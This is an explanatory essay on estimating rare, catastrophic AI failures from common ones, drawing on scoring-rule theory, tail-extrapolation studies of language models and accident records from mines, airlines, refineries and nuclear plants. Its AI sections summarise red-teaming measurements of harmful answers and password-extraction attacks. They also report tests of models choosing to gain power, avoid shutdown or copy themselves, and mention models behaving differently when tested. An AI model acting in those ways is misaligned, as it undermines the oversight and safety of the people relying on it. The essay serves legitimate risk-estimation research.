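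A small error in the estimated shape of the tail can cause a large error in the estimated chance of a catastrophe. Suppose the chance that an incident costing over $1 million exceeds $x million is x^(−α). If α is 1, half of these incidents exceed $2 million and one in 1,000 exceeds $1 billion. If α is 2, a quarter exceed $2 million but only one in a million exceeds $1 billion. A few dozen incidents could distinguish these two values of α, but only if the same formula holds at every size above $1 million. Attempts to extrapolate from AI test data depend on similar assumptions.

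### How little a wrong tail costs

A good scoring rule might reveal errors that a calibration test misses. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is a common choice for scoring whole distributions. It sums the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be z or less?" over every possible z. Lower scores are better, and the CRPS is proper.

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no proper scoring rule can reliably detect a wrong tail, provided the expected scores are finite. Let G be the true distribution and H one with a heavier tail. Mix them to make a forecast:

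F = (1 − λ)G + λH.

If outcomes came from F, a proper score would on average rank F at least as high as G. All but a fraction λ of those outcomes would come from G, so if F scored much worse than G on them, its advantage on the rest would be too small to compensate. The expected penalty for reporting F when G is true is therefore at most λ/(1 − λ) times a constant, and it approaches zero as λ does. But however small λ is, the ratio of F's tail probability to G's grows without limit as outcomes become more extreme.

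For example, suppose the true probability of exceeding x is e^(−x), the heavy-tailed distribution's is 1/(1 + x)², and λ is 0.001. The true forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.5, and the mixture's is worse by about 0.00000003. At x = 20, the true probability is 1 in 485 million, and the mixture's is 1,100 times higher, at 1 in 440,000. The penalty is the same if the mixture is the true distribution and the forecaster leaves out the heavy tail, which is the more worrying mistake for AI risk.

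Using several scoring rules at once doesn't solve the problem. Allen and colleagues prove that if a collection of rules always separated the truth from every heavier-tailed forecast by some minimum margin, its largest penalty would be infinite whenever the true tail was heavier than the forecast tail. A forecaster who slightly underestimated the tail would then get the same infinite penalty as one who greatly underestimated it.

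The theorem is about the far end of the tail. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that people often care about less extreme quantities, such as a high quantile or expected shortfall, which are easier to score. Whether damage exceeds $1 billion is a yes-or-no question, and a strictly proper score penalises a wrong answer, though only very slightly.

Suppose the true probability is 0.01 and a forecaster reports 0.0001. The expected Brier score gets worse by (0.0001 − 0.01)², or about 0.0001. Someone who gave a fair coin a 49% chance of landing heads would lose the same amount. The expected logarithmic score gets worse by

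0.01 × ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.036 nats,

where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. This is a heavier penalty, equal to giving the coin a 37% chance of heads, but still a mild one for being wrong by a factor of 100. If an agency averaged this forecast with 99 precursor forecasts, the penalty would fall to 0.00036 nats, or about a millionth of a point on the Brier score. Slightly better guesses about release dates would easily make up for it.

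At 0.036 nats per forecast, it would take about 83 independent forecasts, on average, to favour the true probability by a factor of 20. In the 43% of runs of 83 with no catastrophe, the forecaster who said 0.0001 would have the better score.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Ordinary events outweigh rare ones in an average score. But *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that grading forecasters only on the disasters rewards people who always predict disaster.

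They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a perfect forecaster, who knew the current average, with an "extremist", who added 2.5 to the perfect forecast every time:

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecaster scores far worse than the perfect forecaster overall but better on the largest outcomes. This advantage depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When Lerch and colleagues made them easier to predict, the perfect forecaster scored better on the extremes too. They also found a similar change in ranking in real forecasts of American growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model with the best overall scores did worse than a simpler one when they graded only the most extreme tenth of the quarters.

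The same thing happens with a single probability. If scores count 100 times as much when a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% gets the best expected score by reporting about 50%. If scores count only when a catastrophe happens, the best report is 100%.

People judge forecasters by whether they warned of a disaster that then happened. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the economists who had predicted it gained a reputation for superior forecasting. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were cleared on appeal. After an AI disaster, the public would probably listen most to whoever had given the highest estimate, even if that person had been predicting disasters every year.

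The solution is to grade every case, including those in which nothing happened. Evaluators can still look separately at all forecasts above, say, 5%, because that selects cases by forecast rather than by outcome. A weighted CRPS can also emphasize the tail while still grading every case. It adds up the Brier scores only for thresholds above some high level, and in the simulation it ranked the perfect forecaster first again.

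If no outcome has ever passed the chosen threshold, weighted scores always favour the forecast with the lighter tail, as Lerch and colleagues explain. They tested this with samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution, comparing a normal distribution, whose tail was too light, with a forecast halfway between the normal and the true distribution. As they raised the threshold, the weighted scores became more likely to favour the normal distribution, even though it was the worse forecast.

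### Training forecasts to get the tail right

Another approach is to build tail calibration into the forecasting model. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tried this with wind speed forecasts for 124 British weather stations. They counted speeds above 12.5 metres per second as extreme, about the top 2.5% of observations.

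Their first finding is that models with similar scores can differ widely in tail calibration. They trained the same type of neural network 100 times, changing only the random elements in training. All 100 had nearly the same CRPS and good overall calibration, but their tail calibration ranged from reasonable to very poor. If the same were true of Abaluck's evaluators, several could have equally good precursor records and very different errors about catastrophes.

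Wessel and colleagues then added a penalty for tail miscalibration to the training. In the simplest of their three models, this improved tail calibration by 65% but made overall calibration 187% worse. Overall calibration error had been very low to begin with, so the gain in the tail was larger than the overall loss in absolute terms. Adding a weighted CRPS to the neural networks' training avoided this trade-off, improving their tail calibration by 49% on average and their overall calibration by 10%.

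The penalty has to cover errors in both occurrence and severity. When the model was penalised only for errors in severity, it got better at predicting severity but much worse on every other measure. Severity errors, like the grades in the forecaster's dilemma, are measured only in cases where the extreme event happened.

For AI, this suggests that a regulator who selects or trains evaluators purely on their precursor scores may be missing an easy improvement. Scoring forecasts of the largest recorded incidents separately would at least identify evaluators who already forecast those incidents badly. It would not test their forecasts of catastrophes. Even with 21 months of daily training data, Wessel and colleagues could not study wind thresholds above 12.5 metres per second, a speed that often does no harm.

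## Estimating rare AI failures from common ones

The strongest technical case that calibration on common failures carries over to rare, severe ones comes from tests of AI models. A developer can run the same model on thousands of queries and measure how close each one came to causing a failure. If severe failures continue the pattern that milder ones follow, the developer can use a modest test to predict failures too rare to appear in it.

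Developers need to predict rare failures because users send far more queries than any test includes. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect behaviour that never appeared during development to become prominent once a model is widely used. If a model answers a million queries a day, and each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, it will give about one harmful answer a day.

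### A failure probability for each query

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that gets a refusal on one try may get a harmful answer on another. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it answered each one once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

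Each query has a failure probability, the chance that the model's answer to it will be harmful. A query that fails once in 1,000 tries will almost always pass a single test, but it is much more likely to fail than one that fails once in a billion. These probabilities can serve as precursors even when every answer in the test was harmless.

### Extending a straight line

Extreme value theory describes the largest of many outcomes, as well as the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold. Just as the average of many independent outcomes tends to follow a bell curve, the largest tends to follow one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Outcomes with a fixed upper limit usually lead to one type, and outcomes with a very heavy tail lead to another. The third, the Gumbel distribution, arises when the tail thins out about as fast as that of a bell curve or an exponential.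 Engineers use results like these to estimate the size of a once-in-1,000-years flood from a century of river records.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, assume that AI failures have a tail of the Gumbel kind. Their "Gumbel-tail method" has five steps:

1. Estimate the failure probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Riskier queries have higher scores.
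3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The highest of 1,000 scores is roughly a one-in-1,000 score, the next is roughly a two-in-1,000 score, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
5. Follow the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release. The score there is −(log n + b)/a. Converted back to a probability, it is the forecast for the riskiest of the n queries.

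Suppose the line gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ for the riskiest of 100 queries and 10⁻³ for the riskiest of 1,000. The exponent shrinks in magnitude from 5 to 3, a factor of 0.6. A straight line on this scale means it shrinks by the same factor each time queries become ten times rarer, so the next exponents are 1.8 and 1.08. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then fail about 1.6% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 8%. A test of 1,000 queries can therefore be used to predict these higher failure rates even if none of its queries fails more than about once in 1,000 tries.

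### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. Another AI model wrote 100,000 queries about how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, the researchers measured the probability that the tested model would reply with one particular harmful sentence. They then used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

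For comparison, they also made forecasts with a log-normal fit, which uses all the test scores instead of only the top ten:

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest query: average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Riskiest query: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries: average error, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |
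| Share of queries above a set risk level, from 1,000 test queries: average error, in powers of ten | 0.76 | 4.04 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten means missing by a factor of about 50, but 72% of all forecasts were within a factor of ten. The figure was 86% for forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000. The average probably includes some very large misses.

The log-normal fit does worse because ordinary queries, which make up most of the test, largely determine its shape. On the task in the last row of the table, its error rose from 3.31 to 4.04 as the test grew from 100 queries to 1,000, while the Gumbel-tail error fell from 0.84 to 0.76. This is some evidence for transfer from precursors, but only from the most severe ones. An agency that averaged over every event in a precursor record would likewise let ordinary events largely determine its estimate.

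Jones and colleagues also show that total risk can be high even when no single query is very risky. If 500,000 queries each have a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is over 99%.

Another experiment tested what models might do of their own accord. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option involved gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, and the researchers varied the instructions describing its job. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. When no instructions in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, the average errors were 14 points for their forecasts and 18 for the log-normal fit. The method's advantage was therefore smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. A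 model may also act differently in practice than it does when answering an invented question.

### Measuring small probabilities cheaply

One particular sentence is a crude stand-in for all the harmful answers a model could give. Jones and colleagues repeated part of the misuse experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku by drawing 100 or 500 answers to each query and checking them for a key term. In three cases out of four, they correctly predicted whether the highest failure probability would exceed 50%. But drawing that many answers takes a lot of compute and still misses failures that happen once in 10,000 tries.

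Angell and colleagues need only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers because they use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. Then they weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If the unsafe version gives an answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 100,000, each appearance counts as 0.0001 of a failure. With 500 answers, they can estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000.

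These estimates depend heavily on how a request is worded. With the model Phi-4, one request had a failure probability of about one in a million, but the probability was 19% for the riskiest of 25 rewordings. The estimate for a single query is therefore not a good guide to how likely the model is to fail when users word the same request differently.

A large set of queries can give better predictions. Angell and colleagues took 7,725 reworded requests and used 30% of them to predict the highest failure probability among the rest, with good results. However, they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request would have had versions in both groups. The result therefore shows how well the method predicts failures on new wordings, but provides little evidence about new kinds of request.

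### When deployment differs from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. They suggest that developers could come close to this by testing on past queries or running a small trial release, but they did not study what happens when the assumption fails. It can fail because attackers change their queries when they see what works, and users find new uses for a more capable model. The method also requires that the model stays the same and does not behave differently when tested.

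The evidence has other limits. Jones and colleagues tested only models from 2024 and forecast to at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, though real deployments can be far larger. Each test was a single exchange. Neither study covered models that reason before they answer or work through many steps, though Angell and colleagues note that models increasingly do both.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, prove that test and deployment distributions can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference and still have very different tails. In their proof, deployment matches the test except that two of the N deployment queries come from a much riskier group. As N grows, the overall difference shrinks towards zero, but the gap in the tail does not.

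A developer can allow for the difference between the test and deployment distributions if they can put an upper bound on it in the tail. Suppose queries above any high risk score are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test. A developer who expects 10,000 deployment queries can then forecast for 100,000 instead. This does not allow for the forecast's other errors.

### Three sources of error

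Schwarzer and Niekum also work out why a Gumbel-tail forecast goes wrong when the distributions are the same. The forecast score minus the actual highest score is approximately

rank term + curvature term − occupancy term,

plus a remainder that is negligible for some tails but not for others.

The rank term is the error from random sampling. The highest of 1,000 test scores may actually be a one-in-300 or one-in-5,000 score, which changes the slope of the fitted line. This error differs between models only in scale. With ten scores, it makes forecasts too high on average, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated about two times out of three.

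The curvature term appears when the tail isn't straight. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line as queries get rarer, and too low if they rise faster. A different formula for the tail might reduce this error.

The occupancy term appears when deployment includes a rare, dangerous kind of task that the test happened to miss. It always lowers the forecast.

### A kind of failure that the test missed

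Suppose three tasks in every 10,000 are of a kind that the model handles very badly. A test of 100 tasks includes none of them with probability

(1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 97%.

The chance that at least one turns up among 10,000 deployment tasks is

1 − (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Multiplying the two gives a 92% chance that the test misses the problem and deployment runs into it.

If the ordinary tasks lead to a forecast of a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure on the riskiest deployment task, and the model fails on the rare kind half the time, the forecast is 500 times too low. This error would not be detectable from the 100 test scores, because they would be the same if the rare kind did not exist. The test would need about 10,000 tasks, as many as the deployment, to have a 95% chance of including at least one rare task.

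The main objection to treating catastrophes as larger versions of common failures is that the worst failures may not follow the same pattern as the precursors, even if a straight line fits the precursors.

Schwarzer and Niekum found large underestimates with real queries too. They took 85,601 real chatbot users' prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. Forecasts based on 44 test prompts were too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear trend with model size.

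Those factors describe the worst case for each model and come from a very small test. In another analysis, Schwarzer and Niekum used a similar offensive-word score on one small model and forecast to ten times the size of the test. The forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000, so a regulator could not have corrected them by always adding the same margin.

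### Training a model to fail predictably

If a model's scores on common tasks carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common tasks can predict the rare scores well. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

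A model could also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without safeguards, forecasts improved while the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks the part of each adjustment that would raise a task's risk score.

They tried this in two small experiments. In a password game, they told a small language model never to reveal a password. Each test had 44 attempts to extract it and each deployment had 891, of which about 0.3% were specially optimised attacks. Training reduced the squared forecast error for new passwords by a factor of about 60, so the error itself fell by a factor of nearly eight. Ordinary safety training, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six.

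The other experiment used an agent that had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. Only about 0.15% of the layouts had traps, so a test of 96 layouts usually had none, while a deployment of 1,920 almost always had at least one. Training with the new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but training the agent only to perform better reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method did better only after the researchers also corrected both sets of forecasts, which brought the reduction to a factor of 52 for the new method and 26 for the ordinary training.

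On the toxic prompts, the first training runs ruined the models, whose replies turned into strings of asterisks. A version of the training that limited how far the scores could move cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the models still answered almost all ordinary questions normally.

These results suggest that regulators don't have to treat a model's unpredictability as fixed. But the training sets included the optimised attacks and the layouts with traps. A developer can't train on a kind of failure nobody has thought of, so the remedy works best for dangers that are rare but already known.

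### Rare events as chains of commoner ones

Another way to estimate a rare event is to break it into steps. Multilevel splitting uses the fact that a system usually has to pass through milder states before it reaches an extreme one:

P(catastrophe) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(catastrophe | last level).

If there are six steps and each has a probability of 0.1, the product is one in a million. Seeing the event even a few times by direct sampling would take millions of runs. With splitting, a researcher might start 1,000 runs and keep the 100 that get furthest. The researcher then makes varied copies of these to get back to 1,000, and repeats the process until some runs reach the final level.

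Small errors compound, though. If each of the six estimates is too high by a factor of 1.5, the final answer is too high by a factor of 1.5⁶, or about 11. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, they partly cancel, and the typical combined error is a factor of about 2.7.

Splitting works because a computer can copy a run that has reached level 5 and try level 6 a thousand times. Nobody can do that with a real attack. If forecasters treated Abaluck's biological attack as a chain running from a safeguard failure to a million deaths, they could build a track record on the early steps but not on the last ones. The chain would also leave out attacks that skip a step, like the attacks without a safeguard failure on which Dora and Emil disagreed.

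Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried splitting on models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a model given random text would rank a particular token (a word or part of a word) as most likely to come next. The true probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ and were roughly known from an earlier project that ran about four billion random inputs.

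Text is hard to vary in small steps, so the researchers worked with the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a token. They kept the cases in which the target token came closest to being chosen, varied them, and repeated the process, raising the threshold each time until the model chose the target token.

Methods that search for inputs often found nothing and estimated zero, which a logarithmic score penalizes infinitely. Parulekar and Liu designed a proper scoring rule that stays finite for such estimates. Another method that, like splitting, works inside the model avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting had less overall bias, but its errors varied more from token to token, and some estimates were far too low.

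Splitting generally scored better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but the other method scored better when underestimates were penalized more, because its errors were mostly overestimates. Parulekar and Liu suggest that people auditing catastrophic risks may prefer a method that overestimates.

Their results show that estimates down to one in a billion are possible when researchers can check them against billions of samples, though the rarest true values were calculated from only about four occurrences each. Nobody has shown that the method works on models of modern size, and Parulekar and Liu present its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety guarantee.

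### Estimating a failure without finding one

Importance sampling and splitting both push a model towards failure, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that provoking severe failures could itself be dangerous. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) sets out a research programme to avoid this. It aims to estimate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe from the model's internal structure, without finding any input that makes it do so.

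Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. If they are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling. But if a harmful plan in the model activates all 20 together, the probability could be as high as 1%.

The Alignment Research Center gives a simple example of how such a calculation can go wrong. One layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no answer, and the next computes the same answer again and checks that the two agree, which they always do. A method that models one layer at a time may treat the answers as independent coin tosses and estimate a 50% chance of agreement.

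The centre argues that rough estimates could still be useful, because a model that sometimes deliberately causes a catastrophe should do so far more often than a harmless model would cause one by accident. When the centre published the research programme, its methods had not outperformed importance sampling. They also depend on software that can recognise a catastrophic action, which the centre did not know how to build.

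## Whether small accidents foretell large ones in mines, airlines and power plants

Tests can measure how often an AI model fails, but there have been too few serious AI accidents to tell whether labs with many small accidents go on to have large ones. Mines, airlines, refineries and nuclear plants have counted both small and large accidents for decades. Their records are the best available evidence on one of the four premises behind transfer, that precursors and catastrophes share causes.

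Accident records can show whether one kind of accident predicts another, but whether a person or an AI model forecasts well is a separate question. If mines with many near misses were no more likely than other mines to have deaths, someone who predicted near misses well would have no advantage in predicting deaths, except perhaps as a good forecaster in general. If near misses do predict deaths, the forecaster still has to know how strongly, and forecasts of near misses don't test that.

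### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, concluded that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers still draw these numbers as a triangle, and many use it to justify focusing on minor accidents. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) separates two claims in this tradition. One is about the ratio of small accidents to large ones, and the other is that both have similar causes.

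The ratio can hold even when minor and fatal accidents have different causes. Suppose that in one year a factory has 300 near misses from falling boxes, 29 cut hands and one death from a chemical explosion. If better shelves halve the number of falling boxes, someone relying on the ratio would expect deaths to halve too, even though the risk of an explosion hasn't changed.

Later researchers have had no access to Heinrich's data and don't know whether the data came from one workplace or a whole industry. More recent figures don't fit a constant ratio of injuries to deaths. According to *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, published by the American Society of Safety Professionals, the rate of non-fatal injuries at work in the United States fell by 51% over 15 years, while the death rate fell by only 25.5%. Deaths per non-fatal injury therefore rose by about half.

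The same study examined accident reports from seven multinational companies, and the researchers judged that 21% of the cases had caused, or could realistically have caused, a death or very serious injury. In a sample of 90 cases, breakdowns in life-saving rules and programmes accounted for 42% of this dangerous group and none of the others. Some of that difference comes from the method, because the researchers sorted the cases by how dangerous the situation was before they compared causes. They also left out fires and explosions with several deaths. Still, the result suggests that a minority of small accidents may be useful precursors of deaths, and that counting them together with the rest hides the signal.

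### Fatal accidents in American mines

Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), in *Heinrich Revisited*, tested the triangle on 27,466 American mines from 2000 to 2012. They used each mine's accidents in one year to estimate its chance of a fatal accident in the next. Large mines have more accidents of every kind, so the researchers did the analysis twice, the second time controlling for hours worked:

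| One more of these in a year | Next year's fatal accident risk multiplied by | The same, controlling for hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Most of the 6.63 figure seems to come from the size of the mine, which a forecaster could have learned from its payroll. Moore and colleagues treat the two columns as upper and lower limits. Hours worked also affect how many small accidents a mine has, so controlling for hours may remove part of a real effect.

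Suppose a mine has a 1 in 500 chance of a fatal accident next year. Using the lower limits, one more near miss raises that to 1 in 490, and one more permanently disabling injury raises it to 1 in 365. About 16 near misses would raise the risk as much as one disabling injury. The most severe precursors were the most informative, as in the tests of AI models, but informativeness did not rise steadily with severity. Injuries that led to lost workdays are worse than near misses, yet they had no detectable effect once the researchers accounted for hours.

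The risk of a fatal accident rises more consistently with severity when severity is measured by total workdays lost. Controlling for hours worked, mines that lost more than 100 days in a year were 2.69 times as likely to have a fatal accident the next year as mines that lost none. Mines that lost 17 to 100 days were 1.79 times as likely, and those that lost fewer than 17 did not differ significantly from mines that lost none. Anyone who grades AI incidents by severity will also have to choose a scale, but won't have 668 fatal events, as the mining data did, to test which scale predicts them.

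The immediate causes of small and fatal accidents were very different:

| Cause | Share of near misses | Share of permanently disabling injuries | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof falls | 73% | 2% | 9% |
| Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors | 0.4% | 15% | 29% |
| Machinery | under 0.3% | 24% | 19% |
| Handling materials | under 0.3% | 46% | under 1.4% |

Near misses still predicted deaths, even though most near misses were roof falls and most deaths had other causes. Moore and colleagues point out that prediction doesn't require the two to have the same cause, and suggest that a mine's safety culture may affect both. But safety culture would itself be a shared cause, though an indirect one. For example, careless managers may neglect both the roof supports and the brakes on the trucks.

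Moore and colleagues also expect that reducing near misses will reduce deaths, whether or not the two share a cause. The data don't show this. If careless management causes both near misses and deaths, better roof supports will prevent roof falls without making the trucks safer. A mine can also lower its count by reporting fewer near misses, and the researchers expect that mines already under-report minor events.

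The study did not test whether small accidents predict disasters. The researchers recorded only whether a mine had any fatal accident in a year, which turned 772 deaths into 668 events. The 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 people, counts the same as an accident that killed one. They did this so a single disaster would not distort the results, which is sensible for a study of ordinary deaths. Their multipliers are also associations within past data, so they don't show how well anyone would have forecast the deaths.

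### Airlines with more accidents and fewer deaths

Airline records seem to point the other way. Barnett and Wang, in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), compared the non-fatal incidents and accidents of major US airlines with their passenger death risk, from January 1990 to March 1996. Death risk is the probability that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight will die in an accident:

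death risk = (sum, over all flights, of the share of passengers killed) / (number of flights).

A crash that kills everyone adds 1 to the top, and one that kills a fifth of the passengers adds 0.2.

Airlines with more non-fatal accidents had a slightly lower death risk, whereas they should have had a higher one if small accidents foretold large ones. The correlation with death risk was −0.10 for incidents and −0.29 for accidents, and it was more negative, at −0.34, when only serious accidents were counted. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together perfectly, and −1 means that one falls perfectly in step as the other rises.

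These correlations are weak evidence because they are based on few airlines and few fatal crashes. With ten airlines, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in absolute value to be statistically significant. The large, long-established US airlines had only 15 accidents that killed passengers from 1987 to 1996, and Barnett and Wang found that the differences in death risk between these airlines could have been due to chance. USAir's risk was about five times that of the others in that decade, but about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. If the airlines were equally safe, no precursor could have shown which was the most dangerous.

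Changes over time are more informative. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled on major US domestic airlines while passenger death risk fell by a factor of three, so death risk per reported event fell by a factor of six. A forecaster who predicted the rise in incidents perfectly but assumed that death risk per event would stay the same would have overestimated death risk sixfold. Fuller reporting may explain some of the rise in incidents, but the forecast would have been just as wrong.

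Barnett (2007), in *Measure for Measure*, made a similar comparison year by year from 1987 to 2006. Accidents per million departures had a correlation of −0.18 with death risk, which is well within the range of chance for 20 years of data. Hull losses, in which the aircraft is damaged beyond repair, are much closer to deadly crashes and had a higher correlation of 0.56, but part of that correlation is automatic because many hull losses are deadly crashes. All these figures are about 20 years old or older, and fatal crashes became even rarer over the period they cover.

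The link may be weak because airlines fix the problems they recognise. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* describes a study by Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of airline near misses from 1990 to 2007. They found that airlines learned from near misses in recognised categories that had already caused accidents, but tended not to learn from others. A rise in recognised near misses may therefore lead to repairs that prevent the next crash, while the remaining dangers are more likely to be ones nobody is counting.

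In March 2000 a Southwest Airlines flight landed too fast at Burbank, California, went through a metal fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a petrol station. The pilots had used a steep, fast approach that had worked before. Each earlier success looked like evidence that the approach was safe, when it could have served as a warning.

Even a carefully measured near miss can be hard to interpret. In one month, aircraft on the ground at Memphis came within three seconds of a possible collision in about one in 3,300 encounters, compared with about one in 18,600 at John F. Kennedy airport in New York. Memphis may have been more dangerous, or its pilots and controllers may have been better at working with aircraft close together. Barnett cites an Air Canada jet that ran out of fuel in 1983 and landed on an abandoned airstrip without any deaths. The accident exposed a serious failure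 in fuelling, but it also showed that the crew could recover from one.

An AI lab that reports many containment failures could likewise be careless, or it could be unusually good at finding and fixing them. A forecaster who correctly predicts the number of reported failures may not know which is true.

### The injury rate at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting part of the plant. The liquid shot out of a stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board found in its final report (2007) that BP had focused mainly on personal injuries. The refinery's very low injury rate misled BP about how well it was preventing explosions.

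Small and large accidents need different precautions. Handrails and protective clothing prevent many injuries, but preventing an explosion depends more on sound pipes, working gauges and trained operators. BP had set targets to cut the budget by 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005, while much of the refinery's equipment was in disrepair. Government inspectors could also miss the risk of an explosion because they concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates.

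According to Insurance Journal (2012), the CSB found the same focus on worker injuries at BP and its drilling contractor before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster.

Texas City did have useful precursors. The system that released the liquid had been involved in eight earlier incidents, but BP had investigated only two of them as safety incidents. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of startups, and stayed there for over an hour in nearly half. The CSB describes the final startup as similar in kind to these but more serious in degree.

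That doesn't tell us how likely such a startup is to cause an explosion. The CSB investigated Texas City because it exploded, and other refineries may have overfilled towers for years without a disaster. The case is still strong evidence that precursors should involve the same physical process as the catastrophe. By 2005 a forecaster could have built an excellent record of predicting the refinery's injury rate without ever learning about the tower.

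CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) credits the investigation with leading to a 2010 standard that gives refineries separate indicators for process safety. Among Abaluck's validation events for AI, security incidents are closer to process failures such as overfilled towers, while release dates are more like injury rates.

### Putting a probability on each near miss

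Nuclear regulators count near misses and also estimate how close each one came to disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The law requires power plants to report certain faults and incidents, and the NRC has inspectors at every plant, so plants cannot easily leave one out.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes the basic method, which is to calculate the probability of a catastrophe given that a precursor has occurred. Analysts take a computer model of the plant, mark whatever failed during the event as failed, and leave the remaining equipment and operators with their usual chances of failure. They then calculate how likely the event was to end in damage to the reactor core. If a component was broken but nothing else happened, they calculate how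 much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

Here is a simplified example. A plant loses its outside power supply and has two backup generators, each with a 1 in 50 chance of failing. If both fail, there is a 1 in 20 chance that workers won't restore power in time. The probability of core damage is

1/50 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1 in 50,000.

If one generator is already out of service, the first factor becomes 1 and the probability rises to 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the factors is valid only if the generators fail independently, so real analyses also use common-cause failure models.

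The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if the probability is at least one in a million, and calls it significant at one in 1,000. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists the significant ones, including these:

| Event | Estimated probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, 1975: an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle starts a fire that disables safety systems | 40% |
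| Davis-Besse, 1977: a relief valve sticks open | 0.1% |
| Rancho Seco, 1978: failed instruments lead to a loss of cooling water | 30% |
| Davis-Besse, 2002: inspections reveal a damaged reactor vessel head and other faults | 0.6% |

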